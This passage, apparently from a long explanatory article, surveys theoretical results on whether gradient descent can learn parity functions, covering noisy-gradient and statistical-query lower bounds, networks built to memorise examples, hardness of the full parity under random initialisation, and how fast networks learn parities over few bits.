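The length in this definition has to be the root-mean-square length of the gradient on a single example, which is what the proof produces. The printed definition instead uses the length of the average gradient, which can be much smaller. For instance, with the hinge loss and outputs between −1 and 1, the gradients for the labels +1 and −1 cancel exactly, so the junk flow would be zero and the bound would rule out learning even a single known target.

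The proof compares the real run with the junk run, which cannot do better than guessing. If the two runs have reached the same weights, their next steps have the same Gaussian noise around slightly different centres. When the centres are a distance δ apart, the probability of any outcome of that step differs between the runs by at most δ/(2σ). Adding these differences over all the steps limits how far the real run's accuracy can rise above one half.

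For parities and full gradients, the typical distance between the centres is at most γG/2^(d/2), where γ is the step size, so after T steps the accuracy exceeds one half by at most about γTG/(2σ·2^(d/2)). If σ is a thousandth of γG, reaching 60 per cent accuracy takes at least 7 billion steps for 90 bits, but the lower bound for 30 bits is only about 7 steps.

Abbe and Sandon state their own result for parities on d bits with a single exponent, d/10. If a network of polynomial size is trained for fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, with a step size and derivative range of at most 2^(d/10) and noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10), its accuracy is below ½ + 2^(−d/10) for all sufficiently large d. The step limit is only 8 at 30 bits, about 1,000 at 100 bits, and just over a billion at 300 bits.

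The noise in this theorem can be extremely small. If we added the same amount to the labels, we could round it away and Gaussian elimination would still work. The failure therefore comes from gradient descent, not from the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels.

Abbe and Sandon also argue that every condition is needed in some form. A large enough network could have a separate part for every possible target, a huge step size could make up for a tiny signal, and a long enough run might find the solution by chance. Without noise, parts of the network could start exactly at local maxima, where even a tiny early change would grow over time.

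### Rounded gradients

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz model finite precision by rounding each entry of the gradient to the nearest multiple of Δ, the gradient precision. They use the hinge loss and start from outputs between −1 and 1, so the gradient has no shared part, only the signal. If Δ is large enough compared with the signal, the first gradient rounds to zero for most targets. The weights then don't change, so every later gradient also rounds to zero.

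Real training doesn't stand still like this, because sampling noise keeps the weights moving. A further theorem therefore adds a random vector ξ_t of length at most σ to the gradient in each step, with entries that are multiples of Δ. Let N be the number of weights, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the model's derivative at every input. For parities, the learner fails if the number of steps T and the step size η satisfy

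T ≤ Δ²·2^d/(32G²N) and η ≤ 1/(2σGT).

Failure here means an average loss of at least about ¾ for some parity, where always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

The proof again follows a run that doesn't involve the target. This time, only the noise moves the weights. The limit on the step size keeps the outputs between −1 and 1 along this run, so the hinge loss stays linear. The squared lengths of the gradients at the run's T points add up to at most T·G²N/2^d on average over the targets. By Markov's inequality, at least seven eighths of the parities have a sum below Δ²/4, so each of their gradients is shorter than Δ/2 and rounds to zero. For those parities, the real run is the same as the noise-only run.

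A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has about 100,000 weights. For this network, with G = 1 and Δ = 10^−7, the theorem rules out success within about four billion steps. But if σ = 1, a run of that length requires a step size η of about 10^−10, which is so small that the noise hardly changes the network's outputs over the whole run. The factor N is unnecessary for parities. It comes from bounding each entry of the derivative separately, whereas Bessel's inequality bounds all the entries together.

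### How the models differ

The table sets out the assumptions behind the four kinds of bound.

| Source of the bound | Error in the gradient or query | Targets | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Adversarial, up to ε | All but a fraction p of random targets | Not in the model |
| Kearns | Adversarial, up to τ | Learner must succeed on every target | Not in the model |
| *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* | Gaussian noise | Average over random targets | Appears as 1/B |
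| Malach and Shalev-Shwartz | Rounding plus independent noise | Proof averages over targets and concludes that at least one is hard | Not in the model |

A learner can reduce random noise by a factor of √n by requesting the same gradient n times and averaging the answers. Averaging doesn't help against an adversary such as Shamir's oracle, which would return the same vector every time. A bound for adversarial errors therefore doesn't apply directly to random ones. Abbe and Sandon note that one could convert Kearns's result by arguing that large random noise mostly masks a smaller adversarial error, but the numbers would be slightly worse than theirs.

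Parities are all about equally hard in these models, so it makes no difference whether we consider the worst target or an average one. The choice matters for classes that mix hard and easy targets. Abbe and Sandon describe a class containing all 2^d parities and every function that agrees with the first input bit on all but d inputs. There are roughly 2^(d²) functions of the second kind, so a random member of the class is almost certainly one of them, and predicting the first bit gives nearly perfect accuracy. The cross-predictability is close to 1. But the parities make the SQ dimension at least 2^d, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn every function in the class.

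These models differ from everyday training in batch size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) studies stochastic gradient descent with batches of B examples and gradients of precision ρ, for networks and training runs of polynomial size. If Bρ² grows faster than the logarithm of the input size, this method can learn only what statistical query (SQ) algorithms can learn. The batch average is then close enough to the population average to be a valid answer to a statistical query with a tolerance of about ρ.

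Ordinary training is far from this regime. The 30-bit network computes about 480 million gradient entries in 50,000 iterations. If each entry is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with 99 per cent probability, all of them are within ρ of their population values once the batch size B reaches about 50/ρ². A precision of 0.01 therefore requires batches of 500,000 examples, and a precision of 10^−7 requires 5 × 10^15. With smaller batches or finer precision, the reduction to statistical queries no longer applies, and stochastic gradient descent can in principle do better than all of these bounds allow.

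## Can gradient descent learn parities in principle?

Stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity in polynomial time if a designer chooses the network and its initial weights for that purpose and each step uses a small enough batch. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which concern learners that receive only averages of limited accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such a bound applies to a real training algorithm only after someone proves that these averages are enough to reproduce the algorithm's run. No such proof can cover every network when each step uses one example.

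In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon construct a network that stores examples in its weights and then solves the resulting equations. A single example contains very little information about the parity, and stochastic gradient descent discards each example after using it for one change to the weights. Abbe and Sandon describe how this makes the method look "memoryless" and likely to fail, but the weights persist from step to step, so they can serve as a memory.

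### A network that works as a computer

The network uses an unusual activation function instead of the ReLU. The function cubes inputs between −1 and 1, and outputs a constant 2 for inputs above 3/2 and −2 for inputs below −3/2. When a unit's input is in either constant range, its derivative is zero, so training cannot change the weights leading into it.

One part of the network is a logic circuit whose units always stay on these flat stretches, so gradient descent never changes it. The units output 2 for "true" and −2 for "false". An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise, and the activation function turns −6 into −2. An OR gate adds 2 instead, and a NOT gate multiplies its input by −1. Gaussian elimination runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size can carry it out.

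The other part, the memory, stores each bit as the sign of one weight, from which two paths lead to the output unit. The circuit can close a path by making the input to a unit on it exactly zero, where the cube function is flat too. While both paths are closed, the bit cannot change. To change it, the circuit opens one of them. If the network's prediction, which is always +1 or −1, is then correct, the squared loss is at its minimum and the weights don't change. If the prediction is wrong, the gradient step reverses the sign of every weight on the open path, including the one that stores the bit.

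This exact reversal depends on the initial weights. Each unit on the path cubes its input, so the output unit's input is proportional to the last weight, the cube of the weight before it, the ninth power of the one before that, and so on. The derivative with respect to a weight w that appears to the power q is proportional to q/w. If the designer makes each w proportional to √q, this derivative is the same multiple of w for every weight on the path, and a single step size turns every w into −w.

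### How the network stores examples

The memory changes only after a wrong prediction, so the network has to be designed to make some wrong predictions. For parities, the circuit first checks whether the new input is a sum, modulo 2, of inputs it has already stored. If it is, the circuit combines their labels to output the correct label. If it isn't, the circuit picks a random label, prepares to store the input with that label, and outputs the opposite label. When the random label is correct, the prediction is wrong, and the gradient writes the example into the weights. Otherwise the prediction is right and the memory doesn't change, so it stores only correctly labelled examples.

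The table follows a possible run for three bits and the hidden string 101.

| Input | Label | Guess | Network's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Example stored |
| 011 | −1 | +1 | −1 | No change |
| 111 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Example stored |
| 001 | −1 | None needed, since 001 = 110 + 111 | −1 | No change |
| 100 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Example stored |

The three stored inputs now generate all eight possible inputs, so every later prediction is correct. In general, the network has to store d examples, and it stores about half of the useful ones it sees. For 30 bits, it needs about 63 examples on average and 930 bits of memory, plus a small counter. The earlier estimate of at least 540 million examples does not apply because the network stores the information that the estimate treats as noise.

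### The universality theorem

The same design works for other learning algorithms. Suppose some algorithm learns a class of targets in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, with accuracy α. Abbe and Sandon prove that a network of polynomial size then reaches an accuracy approaching α after polynomially many steps of stochastic gradient descent, with one example per step. The initial weights don't depend on the target, and a program can compute them in polynomial time. During the learning phase, the network guesses every label at random so that it stores a fair sample of the examples, not just those that some rule gets wrong. Random guesses are unnecessary for parities, because the network can store only examples with one of the two labels and still identify the target.

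A single network can even replace all the learners that stay within a fixed budget of time and examples. It runs every program of up to log log d bits in parallel, tests the results on new examples and keeps the best. Any given learning program is short enough once d is large enough, but d must be extremely large, since log₂ log₂ d is only 5 when d is about four billion. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* also notes that a single network that learned every efficiently computable function would contradict standard assumptions in cryptography.

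The theorem also holds with small errors in the updates. In a second version of the network, every weight can be off by up to 1/(d²t) at each step, where t is the number of examples. The errors do not build up because each memory unit changes only once and the activation function is flat near zero. The proof assumes more than 10^23 input bits. By contrast, even exponentially small noise stops descent on the population gradient from learning parities.

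Hardness theorems therefore have to specify which gradients they cover. Furman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot learn ReLU networks of width proportional to d in polynomially many steps, because these networks can represent the parities. Their definition of gradient descent excludes stochastic methods.

Two further theorems by Abbe and Sandon show what the network depends on. The first is that if each weight has on the order of log d bits, and each step changes far fewer than d/log d weights, stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parities within 2^(d/24) steps. The weights changed in one step hold too few bits to record a d-bit input.

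The second theorem adds Gaussian noise to the initial weights and to every update. If the derivatives of the loss stay moderate, accuracy then approaches 50 per cent as the step size shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, even though the noise in each step eventually becomes much smaller than the update. Smaller steps would ordinarily only slow learning.

### Batch size and precision

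*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath, Malach, Sandon and Srebro) examines how much batch averaging and rounding such a network can withstand. In the paper's model, each example's gradient entries lie between −1 and 1, and each training step averages the gradient over B new examples and rounds the result to a multiple of the precision ρ. The table gives the results for networks and training runs of polynomial size.

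| Precision and batch size | What the best-designed network can learn |
|---|---|
| ρ < 1/(8B) | Whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| Bρ² grows faster than log d | Only what statistical query algorithms can learn |
| In between | At least what statistical query algorithms can learn; the exact power is unknown |

With B = 128, the first condition requires ρ below 1/1024, or just over ten bits of precision. The second is much harder to meet. For the 30-bit network in the experiments, the reduction to statistical queries needed batches of about 50/ρ² examples, so with 128 examples ρ would have to be about 0.6. Rounding that coarse on a scale from −1 to 1 leaves little more than the sign of each entry.

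Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic satisfies the first condition for batches of up to about a million examples. A proof that gradient descent can't learn parities with the levels of rounding and averaging common in training must therefore also restrict the network or its initial weights.

### Recovering one example from a batch

When a step uses more than one example, the gradient mixes them, and the network has to separate them again. Suppose the network estimates what fraction of a batch of B examples has some property. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/B, so an estimate that is off by less than 1/(2B) rounds to exactly the right value. The network can therefore count the examples that have the property.

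The extraction procedure uses these counts to determine an example bit by bit, with a new batch in each round. It treats the label and the input as one string and keeps a prefix, which is empty at first. In each round it counts the examples that start with this prefix, and how many of them have a 1 at each later position. There are three cases:

- If several examples match, the procedure extends the prefix by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 with probabilities proportional to the counts.
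- If none matches, it tries again with the next batch.
- If exactly one matches, every count is 0 or 1, and together they spell out the rest of that example.

With 128 random examples, about 64 match after one bit, 32 after two and one after seven, so the procedure usually ends soon after that. The string it returns has the same distribution as a fresh random example. On average, the number of rounds grows at most proportionally to d.

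A gradient step can both compute a count and store it. Write the labels as 0 and 1, let Φ(x) be 1 if the input has the property and 0 otherwise, and take the model

p_w(x) = 1 − wΦ(x), starting at w = 0.

At first the model predicts 1 for every input, so it has an error of 1 on examples with label 0 and no error on the rest. The gradient of the squared loss is therefore minus the fraction of the batch that has both the property and label 0. After one step of size 1, w equals that fraction. A model that starts by predicting 0 measures the corresponding fraction for label 1. The full network chains many such models, with new weights for each query, and uses the stored answers to choose the next query.

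To extract m examples with failure probability δ, the proof allows 20m(d + 1)/δ steps. For a 100-bit parity, with 110 examples and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this is about 22 million steps, far fewer than trying every parity would take.

### Full-batch descent on a fixed sample

Full-batch gradient descent uses the same m training examples in every step, so its updates have no sampling noise, but it can also learn parities with the right network. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues show that it can simulate any algorithm that learns from m examples if the precision ρ is below 1/(8m). Since 110 examples almost certainly determine a 100-bit parity, a precision of 1/1024 is again enough. Descent on the population gradient fails because it averages over all 2^100 inputs.

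For full-batch descent, the required precision depends on the size of the whole training set. At a fixed precision ρ, it can extract at most about 1/(8ρ) examples this way, while stochastic gradient descent can extract any number, as long as each batch stays below that size.

The opposite result, that coarse gradients give no more information than statistical queries, is also weaker for a fixed sample. Later gradients depend on information from earlier ones about the same examples, so the proof has to cover every query the learner might make. It requires a sample size at least on the order of the number of weights times the number of steps, divided by ρ². For the 30-bit network and 50,000 steps, the weights times the steps come to 480 million before dividing by ρ². The paper leaves open whether full-batch descent with constant precision can simulate every learner if the network is larger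 or trains for longer.

### How close ordinary networks come

Neither paper presents its networks as a practical method. The simplest version of the network in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* needs at least 10^79 memory units, because repeated cubing makes the signal on each path tiny. Raising inputs to the power 11/9 instead would reduce the number of units to about a thousand. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and say that running the learning algorithm directly would be much more efficient. They also sketch a version with a lower learning rate, where the memory weights start at local maxima so that a slight push sends them towards a new stable value.

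Abbe, Kamath and colleagues use a simpler activation function with five linear pieces. ReLU units would also work if the designer could freeze some weights during training. They too doubt that deep learning in practice resembles their networks, and suggest looking for restrictions on the initial weights that would exclude such designs.

The choice of initial weights also affects more conventional networks. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) compares the gradient for the target with the gradient for random labels at the start of training. If these gradients are exponentially close, noisy stochastic gradient descent stays near 50 per cent accuracy for any polynomial number of steps.

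Barzilai and Shamir identify another property that separates the artificial networks from ordinary ones, the "gradient condition number". It compares the largest possible squared gradient, taken with respect to the outputs of the first layer, with its smallest average value in any direction during training. If this number stays moderate, no single example can change the weights much more than a typical one does. Their lower bounds for plain stochastic gradient descent depend on this number. In the networks that memorise examples, the gradients of some units vanish at certain times, so the number becomes infinite and the bounds don't apply. Techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, help keep gradients stable in practice, but it remains open whether the number is large only for artificial designs.

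Even a simple network can do better than a statistical query bound predicts. Barzilai and Shamir consider parities over a single bit, where the target equals one unknown bit of the input. They cite a result by Amid and Warmuth that stochastic gradient descent on a sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit in about log d steps, where d is the number of input bits. With a million random ±1 bits, 40 examples are enough to identify it, since the chance that at least one other bit agrees with the label on all 40 is less than one in a million.

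An oracle that answers each query with a d-entry vector, with an error of length at most τ, can force a learner to make at least τ²d/2 queries. For τ = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000, that is 5,000 queries. The oracle can concentrate its error on the one entry that matters, while sampling noise spreads over all the entries. The gap between learning from this oracle and learning from samples is exponential in principle, but this target is easy to learn either way, so the example does not suggest that ordinary networks can learn parities over many bits.

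*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) provides the closest link so far between deliberate memorisation and ordinary training. The network has two layers of randomly initialised weights and ReLU hidden units, each of which receives one block of the input. The target is true if at least one block satisfies a hidden list of conditions on its bits. Training begins with a single step on the hidden layer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. This step adds random noise to each hidden unit's bias, separately for every example.

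For a few units, this noise happens to leave the unit active on only a small group of examples. The step then adds 1 to the weight of every bit value that occurs in the group, so the unit has recorded part of the batch. After that, the unit's output on a new input depends mainly on how many of the input's bit values never occurred in the group. Ordinary training of the output layer can combine such units into a good predictor, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

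This form of storage is more natural than a built-in computer because no designer has to assign these units their role. However, with k blocks of k² bits each, useful units are so rare that the network's size and training time grow like exp(k^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A statistical query algorithm that Barzilai cites learns the same class about as fast, so the result does not show an advantage over statistical queries. Barzilai leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent without the added noise could achieve something comparable, and reports a strong belief among researchers that the networks used in practice cannot learn parities efficiently.

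## Why is one fixed parity hard for an ordinary network?

Gradient-variance and statistical query (SQ) bounds concern a parity drawn at random, or the worst parity for a given learner. They leave open whether a network could easily learn one particular parity, such as the full parity. An SQ algorithm can return the full parity without making any queries, yet ordinary networks fail to learn it, as Abbe and Sandon's did on grid images of 169 bits.

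A program could return a fixed target, and a designer could choose initial weights that already compute it, so a theorem about such a target has to restrict the learner. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* therefore distinguishes between learning an unknown target with well-chosen initial weights and learning a given target with random ones. For random weights, the paper conjectures that gradient descent will fail if the average squared correlation between the target and the untrained network's output shrinks faster than any power of d.

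### Symmetry under permuted inputs

Suppose the first-layer weights of a fully connected network are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping two input positions in all the data has the same effect as swapping the matching weights, and the swapped weights are just as likely as the originals. Gradient descent therefore has the same chance of learning the parity over the first 15 of 30 bits as over any other 15. Its success rate on one fixed parity equals its average over all parities of that size, so average-case bounds apply to that parity too.

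Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, turn this into a general theorem. They define the alignment A of a target as the largest average squared correlation that any one function of mean square 1 can have with the permuted versions of the target. For a parity over |S| bits, A is 1 over "d choose |S|". The theorem covers gradient descent on the squared error, with the model's derivative clipped to length R and Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ added to every weight at each step. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, and after T steps of size η,

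Pr(loss ≤ 1 − ε) ≤ ηR√(TA)/(2τ) + A/ε.

For a parity of 15 out of 30 bits, 1/A is about 155 million. If ηR equals τ, the network needs about that many steps for an even chance of noticeable progress. If ηR is a thousand times τ, the bound falls to about 155 steps.

This argument doesn't show that the full parity is hard, because permuting the inputs leaves it unchanged. With 100 input bits, there are about 10^29 parities over 50 bits, but only 4,950 over 98 bits, 100 over 99 bits and one over all 100. Other symmetries don't help either. Flipping the sign of an input bit only reverses the sign of the full parity, which doesn't affect squared correlations. Gaussian weights are also symmetric under rotation, but the theorem applies only to symmetries that preserve the input distribution, and rotations move inputs off the corners of the cube.

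Sign flips are enough to prove hardness for a close relative of the full parity. Let m be the number of ones in the d-bit input x. The target is 0 if m is even, +1 if m has remainder 1 modulo 4, and −1 if it has remainder 3. Permuting the input bits doesn't change this function. But if we flip the bits where a string v has a 1, the number of ones becomes |v| + m − 2(v·x), where |v| is the number of ones in v. Wherever the flipped function is nonzero, it equals the parity over v, up to a sign that depends only on |v| and m. A network with symmetric initial weights that learned the original function would therefore also learn all 2^d flipped versions, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that the alignment is at most 2^(−d).

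The same idea applies to ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, when the target is the sum of the ±1 input bits modulo 8 and the labels have Gaussian noise. If learning parities from noisy labels is as hard as cryptographers assume, fully connected networks starting from symmetric random weights can't learn this target accurately in polynomial time. The case of the full parity remained an open problem.

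### A theorem for every fixed parity

Shoshani and Shamir solved it for networks with one hidden layer of n ReLU units,

N(x) = Σ_j u_j [w_j·x + b_j]₊,

trained on the correlation loss, F = −E_x[h(x)N(x)], where h is the parity over S. The loss is 0 when all the weights are zero and −1 when the network computes the parity exactly. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Each step moves the weights against the population gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise, also with standard deviation σ.

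The theorem requires d ≥ 30 and |S| to be at least both 72·ln(6ndσ) and 72·ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)). After T steps,

|F| < exp(−|S|/18)

with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·exp(−|S|/18). This holds for every parity that is large enough, including the full parity.

The proof starts from the gradient with respect to one unit's weights, which is −u_j times the average of h(x)·x over the inputs that activate the unit. Multiplying h(x) by the bit x_i removes position i from the parity if it was there and adds it otherwise. Each entry of the gradient is therefore −u_j times the correlation between a parity over |S| ± 1 bits and the function that equals 1 when w_j·x + b_j > 0 and 0 otherwise. This function is a weighted majority of the bits, with weights w_j.

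### Random weights against equal weights

The main lemma states that for Gaussian weights w and no constant term, the squared correlation between a weighted majority and the parity over S is small on average:

E_w[(E_x[h(x)·1{w·x > 0}])²] < 6·exp(−|S|/4).

Three bits are enough to illustrate why a weighted majority with random weights correlates so weakly with parity. With probability 0.65, one weight is larger in size than the other two combined. The weighted majority then depends only on that bit, so its correlation with the parity of all three is zero. Otherwise, any two weights together are larger in size than the third, so the function is a plain majority, possibly with some inputs flipped, and its correlation with parity is ¼ in size. The average squared correlation is 0.35/16, or about 0.022, compared with 0.0625 for equal weights.

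To prove the lemma, Shoshani and Shamir write the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs x and y, and average over w first. Let z_i = x_i y_i, which is +1 where the inputs agree and −1 where they differ, and let z̄ be the mean of all d of these signs. The probability that w·x and w·y are both positive depends only on the angle between x and y, and equals ¼ + arcsin(z̄)/(2π). The constant ¼ averages out against the parity, so the quantity to bound is

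(1/2π)·E_z[arcsin(z̄)·∏_{i∈S} z_i].

The arcsine is a sum of powers of z̄. Each term in a power below the |S|-th lacks some z_i with i in S, so that sign appears only once, in the parity, and averages to zero. Only the |S|-th and higher powers remain. These are tiny unless z̄ is close to 1 or −1, which is exponentially unlikely because two random inputs agree on about half their bits.

By contrast, plain majority has a correlation of about 0.4/√d with the full parity on an odd number of bits, so the square of that correlation shrinks only in proportion to 1/d.

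| Bits in the full parity | Squared correlation, equal weights | Average squared correlation, random weights, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.0052 | 0.0026 |
| 101 | 0.0016 | 6 × 10^−11 |
| 301 | 0.0005 | 10^−32 |

The lemma is also far from tight. For seven bits, the arcsine formula gives an average of 0.0007, while the bound is 1.04.

### From small gradients to a failed run

The lemma shows that the gradient is tiny at most weight settings, but it doesn't identify where it is large. Training might reach those settings. For example, the gradient is much larger when the weights are nearly equal.

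To rule this out, Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with an altered one that replaces every gradient shorter than exp(−|S|/18) with zero. The noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. The altered run is a random walk until it reaches a point where the gradient is above this threshold. The position of a random walk has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero at every step, so the lemma applies. It implies that the walk is very unlikely to reach such a point within T steps. A random walk is also very unlikely to end at weights that correlate with the parity.

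This argument works only if the distribution of the weights stays nearly rotationally symmetric. The correlation loss ensures this, because its gradient consists entirely of the tiny signal. The squared loss adds a part to the gradient that doesn't depend on the target and generally breaks the symmetry. With a single ReLU unit and no constant term, however, that part only shrinks the weights towards zero, and Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for this case. If |S| is even and at least 4, some single unit achieves a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²), but the loss during training stays exponentially close to 1. The possible gain is small in any case, as the bound is 0.99986 for a parity of 30 bits.

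### How large the numbers have to be

For the full parity on 2,000 bits, with 2,001 hidden units and σ = 1, the theorem covers about 58,000 steps. Over those steps, the loss stays within 10^−48 of zero, except with a probability of about 10^−44 for moderate step sizes. With the same choices, the theorem needs nearly 1,200 bits to cover even a single step. Yet the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already failed to learn random parities on 30 bits. The theorem establishes that difficulty grows exponentially, but it does not explain the failures found in experiments at these smaller sizes.

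The noise also differs from that of ordinary training because each step adds noise as large as the initial weights. After 58,000 steps of such a random walk, a typical weight is about 240 times its original size.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues) separates the scale of the initial weights from the scale of the noise. In its theorem, the hidden weights start as Gaussians with variance 1/d, and the noise in each step can be much smaller, as long as it does not shrink exponentially with d. For any parity over at least half of the bits, a ReLU network with one hidden layer stays exponentially close to 50 per cent accuracy unless its width, step size or number of steps is exponential in d. The theorem gives no explicit constants, and it too requires the correlation loss. For the hinge loss, the evidence is numerical. With a single ReLU unit, Gaussian weights and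 up to 40 inputs, the signal of the full parity in the gradient appeared to shrink faster than any power of d. A few steps of training on random labels did not increase the signal.

Gradient descent on such networks is therefore weaker than SQ algorithms in general, for which the full parity is trivial. Neither paper covers stochastic gradient descent without added noise. Its sampling noise depends on the current weights and isn't rotationally symmetric, so Shoshani and Shamir's method does not apply. They conjecture that parities are still hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

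### Initial weights of plus or minus one

A network can learn the full parity if every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is called Rademacher initialisation. Each hidden unit is then a majority with some inputs flipped, except that it uses a ReLU instead of a threshold. Its correlation with the full parity has the same size whatever the signs of its weights, and the product of the weights determines whether the correlation is positive or negative. For a unit with 50 inputs and no constant term, the size is 0.057, which is large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

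Two bits are enough to follow the learning process. Take one ReLU unit for each of the four sign patterns, with all output weights at zero. The units with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have correlation ½ with the parity, and the other two have correlation −½. On the correlation loss, one gradient step of size 1 sets each output weight to its unit's correlation. The network then computes

½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|,

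which equals x₁x₂ on every input.

For larger d, a random sample of sign patterns is enough. *Learning High-Degree Parities* proves that one full gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy with on the order of d⁴ ReLU units, or d² if the units' outputs are capped at 5. If the parity leaves out a fixed number a of the bits, the required width is still polynomial in d, with an exponent that grows with a. Stochastic gradient descent also succeeds in polynomially many steps, with any batch size.

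This success depends on the weights being close to ±1. The paper adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to them and proves that the full parity stays learnable when s is at most of order 1/d. When s is above some constant, training fails. The range in between is open. As a rough guide, changing one input bit moves a unit's weighted sum by 2, while the noise shifts the sum by about s√d. Once that shift is comparable to 2, the sum can no longer be used to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. For 50 bits this happens at s ≈ 0.3.

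The experiments fit this estimate. They used ReLU networks with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units, trained on the full parity over 50 bits with the hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy fell as the noise level s increased, though the networks still learned somewhat at s = 0.1 and 0.2. With more input bits, these noise levels also prevented learning.

Training failed at 50 bits with other simple starting weights. In one test, a half, a third or a fifth of the weights started at zero. A first-layer unit with even one zero weight is unaffected by a relevant bit, so initially it has no correlation with the full parity. In another test, each weight started at −2, −1, 1 or 2. Flipping a bit then changes the weighted sum by either 2 or 4, so the same sum can occur with both labels.

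### Activations and architectures that suit the full parity

Abbe and Boix-Adserà earlier used a different activation function, which outputs 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 otherwise. With ±1 weights and 50 bits, a unit with this activation is active only when the input disagrees with its weights in exactly 25 positions. These inputs, about 11 per cent of the total, all have the same label. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove only that one step lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks polynomially with d. They extend this result to all parities over a fixed number of bits, or over all but a fixed number of them, by also starting a suitable fraction of the weights at zero.

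According to *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Nachum and Yehudayoff showed that gradient descent can learn the full parity when all the first-layer weights start at 1. These equal weights build in the fact that every bit counts equally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a recurrent network can also learn the full parity. It has a similar advantage because it reads the bits one at a time and applies the same weights to each, so it only needs to learn to flip its running answer whenever it reads a 1. For a parity over an unknown subset, it would also have to learn which positions to skip.

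Even a network whose architecture matches the target may learn it slowly. The tree tensor network of Furman and colleagues can compute the full parity by combining two partial parities at each branch, using the same small table of zeros and ones each time. But its very flat saddle point occurs for this fixed target.

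## How fast does gradient descent learn a parity of few bits?

Ordinary networks learn a parity if it involves only a few of the input bits. Suppose the target is a parity over k of d bits, and the learner knows k but not the positions. For d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidates, and 25 random examples almost always rule out all the wrong ones. In general, the number of examples needed to determine the target grows only as k log d.

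The number of candidate parities, "d choose k", grows like d^k when k is fixed. Because different parities are orthogonal, even a nearly correct guess is uncorrelated with the target, and statistical query (SQ) algorithms with a fixed tolerance need on the order of d^k queries, about as many as exhaustive search. Gaussian elimination is much faster but needs correct labels. Cryptographers believe that if even a small fraction of the labels is wrong, every algorithm needs time d^(ck) for some constant c. It was an open question how close gradient descent would come to d^k, since an ordinary network has no built-in bias towards targets with few relevant bits.

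### How the relevant weights stand out

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) traced the learning signal to the first gradient. When a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is trained on the correlation loss, it is initially active on inputs with more +1s than −1s. Each entry of the first gradient is therefore, up to its sign, the correlation of a majority function with a parity, as in Shoshani and Shamir's proof. That parity has k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the gradient entries for relevant weights are larger in magnitude. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

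With five bits and a parity over the first two, the gradient entries have size 3/16 for the two relevant weights and 1/16 for the other three. With k relevant bits among d, where k is even and d is odd, the formula for majority implies that the relevant entries are (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the others. For 4 relevant bits among 51, that ratio is nearly 16, but the entries are only 0.0011 and 0.00007. On a single example each entry is 0, +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so reducing the sampling noise to the size of the larger entries takes about 380,000 examples. The gap between the larger and smaller entries shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows like d^(k−1).

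For odd k this signal vanishes, because majority has no correlation with parities over an even number of bits. Adding a constant term to the unit breaks the symmetry and restores the signal.

Further steps amplify the difference. Barak and colleagues calculate this amplification exactly for a simplified network, which divides the inputs into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. On the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so as one grows, the others grow faster. If k = 4 and all weights start at 1, a relevant weight v grows at the rate v³, which gives v = 1/√(1 − 2t) at time t.

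With 100 inputs per block, however, each sum also includes 99 irrelevant inputs, whose total typically has a magnitude of about 10. The relevant bit rarely decides the sign of the sum until its weight is comparable to that magnitude. In this example, the error rate stays above 49 per cent for the first 96 per cent of the time needed to reach perfect accuracy, even though the relevant weights grow fivefold in that period. Barak and colleagues prove that such a plateau takes up nearly all of the training time when k is at least 3 and the blocks are large.

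### Training runs with two to eight relevant bits

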